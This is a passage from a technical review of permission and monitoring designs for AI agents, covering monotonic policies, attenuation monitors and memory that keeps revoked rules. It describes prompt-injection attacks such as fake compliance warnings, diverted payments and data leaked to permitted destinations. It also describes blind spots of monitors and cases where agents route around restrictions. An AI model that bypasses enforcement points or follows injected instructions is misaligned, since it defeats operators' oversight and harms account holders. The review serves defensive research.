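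Without labels, the filter must work out whether the remaining deny rules still cover everything a deleted rule denied. How hard this is depends on the wildcards, the symbols that stand for unspecified text. If the rules use only one kind of wildcard, the filter can check quickly by replacing each wildcard in the deleted rule with a character that no rule contains, then looking for a remaining rule that matches the result. For example, if the deleted rule is "report*", where * stands for any text, the test string is "report#". A remaining rule "rep*" matches that string, so it covers everything the deleted rule did.

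This test fails with two kinds of wildcard, because several rules may cover the deleted one only when taken together. If ? stands for exactly one character, "report" and "report?*" together cover "report*", but neither does alone. Fei and colleagues prove that the problem is then coNP-hard by showing that any method for solving it could also determine whether a logical formula is true for every assignment of its variables. A method that was fast in every case would imply that P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

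A runtime can instead accept a deletion only if a single remaining rule covers the deleted one. This check sometimes refuses a harmless change but never accepts a harmful one. Labels avoid the comparison, because the filter only has to check that each party deletes or replaces only its own rules.

### Thirteen designs in ten systems

Fei and colleagues used their results to predict whether 13 permission designs from ten agent systems would preserve the operator's restrictions. Each prediction used three facts: what another party could change, how the system combined matching rules, and whether it recorded who wrote each rule. All 13 predictions were correct. Five designs preserved the restrictions and seven did not. The remaining design, in OpenAI's Codex, preserved them in its permission check but not in its sandbox, which limits what approved commands can reach.

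The safe designs include Progent's automatic narrowing of permissions and Google's Gemini CLI extensions. A Gemini CLI extension can add restrictions, and when it stops, the system removes exactly the rules labeled with its name.

The researchers ran nine of the designs and checked the other four only against source code or a policy model. The five predictions they recorded before the first run are the most convincing. The others mainly confirm that the three facts are enough to explain how each system behaves.

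Following the bounds would probably inconvenience few users. Of 2,227 Claude Code plugins the researchers examined, only two sent policy updates, and both could keep working under the proposed filter.

### Losing permissions for good

Under a strictly monotonic policy, mistakes accumulate. Anthropic's earlier classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. Anthropic considers this tolerable because the agent gets an explanation and can usually find another way, so a false alarm leads to one retry. If each false alarm instead removed the permission for good, and the alarms were independent, an agent would have a 50% chance of losing a given permission within about 173 harmless actions.

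*APPA* (2026) describes a system that tracks who may read an agent's data, and gives a formal argument that its restrictions eventually stop tightening. The system's labels can only become more restrictive, and there are finitely many of them, so each run can tighten only a finite number of times. The argument does not ensure that the agent can still do its job at that point.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated a related problem, called label creep, in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. Once an agent handled sensitive data, everything it did afterward counted as sensitive too, and the label spread to other agents through its messages. The researchers measured lost usefulness by the share of tool calls that carried the label. As tasks grew from 4 to 20 calls, networks in which messages had to pass through intermediaries fell further behind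 an ideal network with direct links.

Direct links, more agents and keeping sensitive tools with a few agents all reduced the spread, but none could stop it. The researchers conclude that somebody must be able to lower a label. Because the simulation did not use a language model and a sensitive label does not always block a call, the results are better evidence of how restrictions spread than of how much work a company would lose.

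Most current agents are probably far from this kind of lockout. Ding and colleagues found only a few works that deal directly with agents' permissions. The research they surveyed offers ways to grant and check a permission, but almost none to revoke it during use or let it expire. For many operators, removing old permissions is probably more urgent than restoring lost ones.

### Restrictions that an attacker can trigger

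If an agent's permissions shrink whenever it reads something suspicious, an attacker can stop its work by sending it something suspicious. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) described how attackers could exploit a safety filter's false alarms to deny service to legitimate users. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) examined 41 defenses and found that none protected an agent's availability.

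Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, tested this on 51 pairs of tasks. Each pair had a clean version and one in which a document contained a fake compliance warning. The table shows how often the agent completed the clean task but failed the one with the warning:

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Told to put caution first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
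| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

Gemini completed 96% of the clean tasks under both sets of instructions, so the extra caution caused harm only when there was a warning to exploit. Each agent attempted each task once, and the models are not the latest, but the increases are too large to be noise.

Xiao then told the agents to check warnings against official records and labeled each source with how much to trust it. On 15 document tasks with fake warnings, Gemini's completion rate rose from 13% under the cautious instructions to 100%, and GPT-5.4's rose from 33% to 73%. The labels were always correct in this test, which a real system could not guarantee.

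The refusals in these tests affected only one task. Under a monotonic policy, the same trick could permanently remove a permission. An operator can reduce this risk by letting untrusted text trigger only short restrictions and by requiring evidence from a source the attacker cannot edit before making a restriction permanent.

### A false alarm about Alder

Suppose that on Monday the invoice agent reads an email claiming that criminals have taken over Alder's bank account. The company's software immediately denies all payments to Alder. On Tuesday, an employee phones Alder at its usual number and learns that the warning was fake. A genuine invoice for 320 is due on Friday, and Alder sends another every week.

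If the restriction lasts for the life of the system, the agent can never pay Alder again, and one email has permanently removed a supplier from its work. Employees could make the payments by hand, but the attacker could send the same warning about every other supplier. The company has several ways out, each of which requires it to trust somebody or something else:

| Way out | What happens to Alder's invoice | What the company must trust |
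|---|---|---|
| Human approval | A manager approves one payment of 320, and the ban stays | The manager's attention and the accuracy of the approval screen |
| New task | A newly authorized task starts without the ban | Whoever authorizes tasks, and the separation between old and new ones |
| Expiry | The ban ends on Thursday unless somebody renews it | The clock, and the assumption that any danger will have passed |
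| Emergency access | The finance chief overrides the ban and explains why afterward | The finance chief and the later review |
| Two signatures | The finance chief and an auditor both approve lifting the ban | That an attacker cannot deceive or impersonate both |

All five permit a call that the current policy denies, so they are exceptions to strict monotonicity. However, starting a new task does not violate a policy that applies only within one task.

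Human approval is safest when it is narrow. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends approving one named capability for one target, and having the permission expire after the call. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, similarly lets a person release one exact operation before a deadline, and the agent cannot reuse the release or pass it on. If the manager approves the payment of 320 this way, a mistake can cost the company at most 320.

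The drawback is that next week's invoice needs another approval, and frequent prompts lead back to fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and linked 80 of them to users who had let their agents act without prompts. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), every remedy for fatigue in current products either expands what the system trusts or depends on a correctly configured sandbox. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines, so a system shouldn't treat them as evidence that the user wants a wider policy.

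If the manager chooses "always allow", the runtime has to turn that answer into a rule. Fei and colleagues prove that adding the rule is safe for the permission check only if it can never override the operator's deny rules or covers nothing beyond the call the manager approved.

Cloudflare's design requires starting a new task to lift a restriction, which avoids loosening the rules while a possibly hijacked agent is running. But a program that starts each day's task without review would also lift bans that followed real warnings, so a person should authorize the new task after a serious alarm.

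Expiry suits restrictions that rest on weak evidence, but an attacker can wait for them to expire, so some systems also require signs of recovery. In *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026), one large drop in an agent's readiness score restricts it, and several good readings in a row are needed to restore its authority. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* lets authority recover while the supporting evidence remains valid, but tests recovery only in a simulated change of market conditions. Zhang and Zhang's objection applies to both if the agent can produce the good readings itself.

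Emergency access would help Alder fastest, but attackers are good at inventing emergencies, like the expiring discount in October's fake invoices. An override should therefore leave the original alarm open. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) proposes that passing a failed check to a human should not clear it. A qualified reviewer has to resolve the problem or take responsibility for proceeding, and the system records the reviewer's name, decision and reason, and the rule's version.

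### Fast restrictions and slow expansions

A company can also use different procedures for narrowing and widening. In Goujon's design, either of two officials can impose a restriction immediately and notify others afterward. Widening the policy requires both signatures, and the person who drafts the new rule cannot be the auditor who approves it. An attacker would have to compromise or deceive two people to expand the agent's permissions, but only one to restrict them.

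Goujon justifies the fast procedure by arguing that refusing an action by default creates no new security risk. Xiao's results suggest this is too optimistic, because an attacker can use false warnings to shut down legitimate work. The two-signature rule makes that attack more effective, since undoing the damage takes longer than causing it. Goujon proposes monitoring the effect on availability but has no measurements yet.

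Some changes need more scrutiny than others. *AESP* (2026), a protocol for agents that make payments, lists eight kinds of change that require the owner's confirmation. Raising a budget, widening the agent's scope or clearing the list of approved addresses requires a fingerprint, face scan or similar check. Adding one address requires only an explicit confirmation in the app. That may be too lenient for the invoice agent, because the thief needs only one new address to receive the ledger. Fei and colleagues recommend classifying changes by how they affect what the system refuses, which also catches a deletion that looks like routine tidying.

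The fast procedure for withdrawing autonomy has to work when the company needs it. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) presents a formal model in which a supervisor acting alone can withdraw an agent's autonomy, while granting it requires a joint step by the team. The paper's proof does not guarantee that withdrawal will succeed, because the supervisor's own rules might reject the change. Designers have to prove separately that those rules always allow withdrawal, or build an independent way to withdraw the agent's autonomy.

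## What these policies do not protect against

If P_t is the policy in force at time t, a monotonic policy guarantees two things about every call x that runs at that time:

x ∈ A(P_t), and A(P_t) ⊆ A(P_s) for every earlier time s

In words, no call outside the current allowed set runs, and a call that has left the set never comes back. An operator can rely on this only under four conditions:

1. **Complete mediation.** Every action with an outside effect passes through an enforcement point.
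2. **A correct containment test.** The test never mistakes an expansion for a narrowing.
3. **Protected state.** Nobody can edit or roll back the policy, its version number or the set of revoked identifiers.
4. **A sound starting policy.** The first allowed set contains no call that the operator would want to forbid.

The first condition ensures the first half of the guarantee, and the next two ensure the second half. Without the fourth, the formula would still hold, but the set it confines the agent to might include the harmful call. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) sets similar conditions for its monitor, FORGE, and does not claim to prevent unsafe actions that the policy itself permits.

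Removing one condition at a time exposes the invoice agent to different failures:

| Missing condition | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Complete mediation | The company removes send_mail, but the agent runs code that contacts the mail server directly |
| Correct containment test | The test counts addresses instead of comparing them, so swapping in a stranger's address passes as a narrowing |
| Protected state | Somebody restores a backup from before the payment limit fell to 50, and the agent can pay 500 again |
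| Sound starting policy | The first contact list includes a stranger's address by mistake, and every later narrowing leaves it there |

### A starting policy that is too broad

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a bad first grant. Its monitor controls agents that delegate work to one another. Each grant names its holder, a purpose, the kinds of data the holder may move, the permitted operations and destinations, and how many further delegations are allowed. A delegated grant can only narrow these, and revoking a grant also cancels everything derived from it. A trusted program called the adapter writes the first grant.

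With a least-privilege first grant, none of 45 attacks succeeded. Adding a single outside web address for convenience let 30 of the 45 succeed, although the monitor enforced the grant correctly. Of the 11 versions of the adapter's output tested, only two let any attack through, and both included the extra address. Three others blocked all the legitimate tasks. An operator with little time to review a starting policy should probably begin with the destinations it allows.

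A policy written from the user's request can also be too broad when the request is vague. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and 16 of 288 attacks succeeded. In 12 of those 16, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill but had not named the account, so a policy based on the request could not restrict the payee.

NOMOS, their own system, instead compiles rules in advance from an organization's written policy. One of its rules permits payments only to accounts that the user has named or that appear in the transaction history. This rule blocked every payment to the attacker in those tasks, but it also blocked payment of a legitimate bill whose account number appeared only in the bill itself. The invoice agent has the same problem with the supplier's new address.

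Compiling a written policy into rules also introduces errors. When a language model drafted rules from an airline's policy, 36.7% of them had structural defects. For example, "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that also blocked the tools for authenticating the user. NOMOS found such defects with simple checks before the rules took effect.

### Harmful use of a permitted tool

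Even a carefully written policy permits some harmful calls. In the banking tests, NOMOS reduced the attack success rate from 46.5% to zero. But in 8 of the 288 attacks, the agent followed an injected instruction to make a payment and sent the money to someone already in the transaction history. The benchmark did not count these as successful attacks because the attacker received nothing, but the account holder still lost the money.

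The losses were larger with Llama 3.3 70B as the agent. It diverted payments totaling $41,250 in 11 of 140 attacks. Of this, $40,000 went out in four installments during a task in which the user had only asked a question.

An attacker could similarly make the invoice agent pay Alder 500 for an invoice that does not exist, and would profit if Alder were an accomplice. Cutting the limit to 50 makes each false payment smaller, but the agent could still pay fake invoices. Yu and colleagues suggest tying each payment to a request for that particular payment, but they have not tested this. The company could do this by having the enforcement point check the ledger for an unpaid entry with the same supplier and amount.

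Rules about recipients have a similar gap. In one of the travel tasks, the Llama agent emailed the user's passport and credit-card numbers to an address that the user had supplied for a legitimate message. The policy permitted the address, and no rule covered the text of the email.

### Where attenuation is enough and where it isn't

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove (Proposition 1) that this gap is unavoidable for any monitor that decides using the holder, purpose, data labels, operation, destination and chain of grants, but ignores the content and volume of what the agent sends. If a destination is authorized and visible to an attacker, such a monitor must permit some run that delivers a secret there.

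The proof compares a harmless message with one that contains the secret. The two are identical in everything the monitor checks. The monitor permits the harmless message, so it must also permit the one containing the secret.

Suppose an attacker has taken over Alder's mailbox. The invoice agent is allowed to write to Alder, so it is also allowed to send Alder the whole ledger. Passing a narrower permission to a helper does not prevent this if the helper can still write to Alder.

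Reliable data labels give slightly more protection. If trusted software marks the ledger as confidential and the mark survives copying and rewriting, the monitor can block confidential data from being sent to Alder. It still cannot distinguish a secret from a legitimate message when both have the same label, as another supplier's balance and Alder's own would.

Attenuation is therefore enough to keep data away from destinations outside the grant, to stop a helper from gaining authority and to stop it from using revoked authority. Where outsiders can read an authorized destination, the operator also needs to check the content. The tests of DelegateGuard follow this division:

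| Test | Size | Result with DelegateGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that exceed the grant | 45 attacks, 45 legitimate tasks | Blocked every attack and permitted every task |
| Adaptive attacks, most of which stay within the grant | 26 attacks | 3 leaks |
| A wider set of the same attacks | 93 attacks | 9 leaks |
| The same attacks on three more workflows with visible destinations | 84 attacks | 36 leaks |
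| Conversations between agents | 90 runs, half with an attack | Leaks in 9 of 45 attacked runs, down from 38 |
| Complete workflows under five defenses | 450 runs | Leaks in 20% of attacked runs, down from 73% |
| Messages from the Enron email archive | 517,401 emails | Permitted every reply to the user and blocked every copy to an outside address |

The first and last tests mainly confirm that the program follows its own rules, because each forbidden action named something outside the grant. The email archive is large, but the monitor never reads the emails' text. The adaptive attacks are more informative. All three leaks in the first 26 attacks went through comments on a public code repository, the only legitimate destination in that test visible to outsiders. In the test with 84 attacks, the leaks disappeared when the researchers treated every destination as internal.

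A filter that blocked any message containing the secret had no leaks, but it also blocked four of the five legitimate tasks, because those tasks involved sending the same data to people entitled to it. A fixed list of permitted destinations leaked as little as DelegateGuard on the 26 attacks, but in a further test it permitted all ten actions that DelegateGuard blocked. Five of those actions used revoked authority, and the other five sent the wrong data to a permitted destination.

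The company could limit content checks on the invoice agent to its emails to suppliers. A fixed template with an invoice number, an amount and a payment date would leave little room for data from the ledger, much like the fixed summary in Cloudflare's design.

### Calls that do harm only in combination

Sometimes no single call is wrong, as with the file reader and web client in the example from Schneider and colleagues. The invoice agent can leak data in the same way with read_ledger and send_mail. Suppose the company wants to permit the first of these runs and stop the second:

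- read_mail, then send_mail to Alder
- read_mail, then read_ledger, then send_mail to Alder

Both runs end with the same call. A rule whose only input is that call must return the same decision for both, so the enforcement point needs a record of earlier steps.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) defines a policy as a function that returns the probability that an agent's proposed action would violate the policy. Its inputs are the agent's identity, the agent's steps so far, the proposed action, and a record shared by all the organization's agents. Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action.

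The record can be small, since most of their example policies need only a few values that the system updates after each step, such as the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read. The company can tell the two runs apart with a single bit that records whether the agent has read the ledger. The shared record is necessary when two agents are on opposite sides of an information barrier, such as a bank's advisers and its traders, because neither agent's history alone would reveal a breach. The framework is conceptual, and Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments.

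FORGE keeps a more detailed record, a graph of which earlier events may have influenced each later one. One rule blocks an email to an external recipient if the message may depend on both untrusted content and sensitive data. In a small test, an agent with only a warning in its prompt sent top-secret files to an attacker in all five trials. With FORGE, the agent never sent them and still completed the legitimate task every time.

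FORGE's rules reduced task completion more on AgentDojo. Adding them to a simpler defense, which repeats the user's prompt, cut the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%. But when there was no attack, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5%.

Some rules about past steps can loosen permissions, so they are not monotonic. A rule that blocks mail to suppliers once the agent has read the ledger can only tighten, because the agent cannot undo having read it. But a rule that blocks mail until a person has approved it expands the allowed set when the approval is recorded. An operator who wants a monotonic policy has to check whether each rule can loosen.

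A record can also be used to keep a running total. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent a calendar task in which each disclosure was acceptable but the total could exceed what the user had agreed to. The agent, Qwen3-30B, disclosed too much in 22 of 60 runs without a guard and in 20 of 60 with a guard that compared each action with the stated purpose. A guard that tracked the total prevented this in all 60 runs and blocked no legitimate runs. A second model, Gemma 4, never disclosed too much, so the size of the problem depends on the agent. The invoice agent's payment limit has the same weakness, because payments that are each within the limit can still add up to too much.

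Some violations can't be detected from the record of a single run, even a complete one. Suppose a scheduling assistant is allowed to reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. In two runs the user is free at the same times, but the assistant offers ten o'clock when the user's existing meeting is ordinary and eleven when it is a confidential job interview. Each offer is acceptable by itself, but the choice between them reveals something about why the user is busy.

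Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that checks one run at a time, and never raises a false alarm, cannot detect a violation that arises only from two runs together. Each run complies on its own, so flagging either one would be a false alarm. The researchers also asked nine language models to judge the steps one by one. Eight never blocked the leaking runs, and the ninth blocked them in 3 of 30 cases. When the same models saw both runs together, eight detected the violation every time and one detected it in 17 of 30 cases.

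An operator must compare runs or accept false alarms to detect such leaks. The operator can prevent them by giving the assistant only the list of free times, without the reasons, when it writes its offer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no such leak in 80 trials, so agents do not necessarily exploit this gap in monitoring.

### What the agent has already read or done

Removing the invoice agent's read_ledger tool does not erase what the agent has already read. The ledger is still in the text that the model receives at each step, and the agent can copy it into a permitted message. A restriction meant to protect this data must therefore block the ways the agent could send it out, as Cloudflare's Trust Ratchet does before it releases a sensitive response. If the company discovers only later that the data was sensitive, it is safer to end the task and start a new one without the old conversation or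 notes.

A restriction cannot recover a payment that the bank has already accepted. The company could hold larger payments for a few hours before releasing them, so that a revocation during that time could still stop them.

### Another route to the same effect

If the company removes send_mail but lets the agent run code, the agent could write a short program that connects to the mail server, and no enforcement point would check the message. Kaptein and colleagues give a similar example and acknowledge that they assume, but cannot prove, that an agent stays within the environment the monitor controls. Agents sometimes look for such routes without an attacker's help. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions.

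The enforcement point may also miss some of a call's consequences. *AGATE* (2026) notes that a check on tool calls can examine what the agent proposes but cannot observe some effects that later processes or remote services cause. Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend also restricting network connections so that agents cannot contact arbitrary servers directly.

An agent may also get around a revocation by using another permitted tool. If the invoice agent can fill in forms on suppliers' websites, it can still send suppliers messages after losing send_mail. Every call passes through the enforcement point and the monotonic guarantee holds, but the company has removed only one of the agent's two ways to message suppliers. The company needs to identify every tool that can send text outside the company and restrict them together.

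### Revoked rules that remain in memory

Revoking a permission and deleting the text that describes it to the agent are separate steps. Suppose the company cuts the payment limit from 500 to 50, but the agent's long-term memory still has a note that it may pay invoices of up to 500. The enforcement point will block a payment of 400, but the agent may then try to pay the invoice in eight installments of 50, which the policy permits. If the company instead deletes the note without lowering the limit, an injected instruction can still make the agent pay 500.

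Some memory systems mark an outdated note of this kind as invalid but keep it, which preserves the history for audits. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) studied whether agents using five memory systems (Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee) would still receive such notes and act on them.

The researchers wrote nine scenarios. In eight, an old rule permitted something harmful, such as sending personal data to outside vendors, and a newer rule forbade it. The ninth used a stored instruction to grant access. The researchers put both records into each system, asked an ordinary question and gave a model whatever the system returned. The model then chose between a safe and an unsafe action. They tested nine models, with ten trials for each combination of model and scenario.

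Two systems returned the old record along with the new one when the researchers had explicitly marked the old one as revoked. Graphiti did this by default, and mem0 did it once the researchers had switched off its usual filter. In both, the old record ranked above its replacement in every scenario. The models took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials. The researchers then tried several remedies:

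| Remedy | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| An instruction to disregard outdated rules | 37.2% |
| A check on the action the model chose | 18.1% |
| A filter that removed revoked records before the model read them | 0% |

The instruction had little effect because the text did not show which rule was out of date. The check on actions did only moderately well, even though the researchers had identified the revoked rules for it. The rates for individual models ranged from 15% to 60%, with no clear relation to capability. None of the nine is a current frontier model, so newer agents may do better.

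The filter works only if the memory system marks revoked records and lets the application see the marks. When the researchers supplied the rule change as ordinary text, mem0, langmem and cognee never recorded it as a revocation. Zep sometimes did but did not show the mark to applications. For such cases, Shen and colleagues built a guard that looks for contradictory records and withholds the older one. On Zep, the guard reduced unsafe actions only from 364 to 315 out of 810.

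A revoked rule can also survive in the agent's own notes. In a further test on Graphiti, agents that had acted on the old rule recorded their decisions, and new agents later consulted the same memory. When the researchers saved these decisions directly as current records, the later agents acted unsafely in 72% to 83% of runs, even with the filter on. Graphiti's normal process discarded most of the notes, which lowered the rate to between 7% and 13%. Having a second agent review the decision helped little if it used the same memory. With no filter, the reviewer also chose the unsafe action in 341 of the 354 runs in which the first agent had.

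In another test, agents with simulated tools used a dangerous one in 62 of 360 runs without a defense and in 8 with the memory filter. A guardrail that refused dangerous shell commands left the figure at 62, because the old rules encouraged other dangerous actions that it did not cover. Short lists of forbidden commands have this weakness, but a default-deny policy that no longer permitted those actions would have blocked them whatever the agent remembered. The company should therefore change the permission first, then remove the old rule and any notes the agent based on it.
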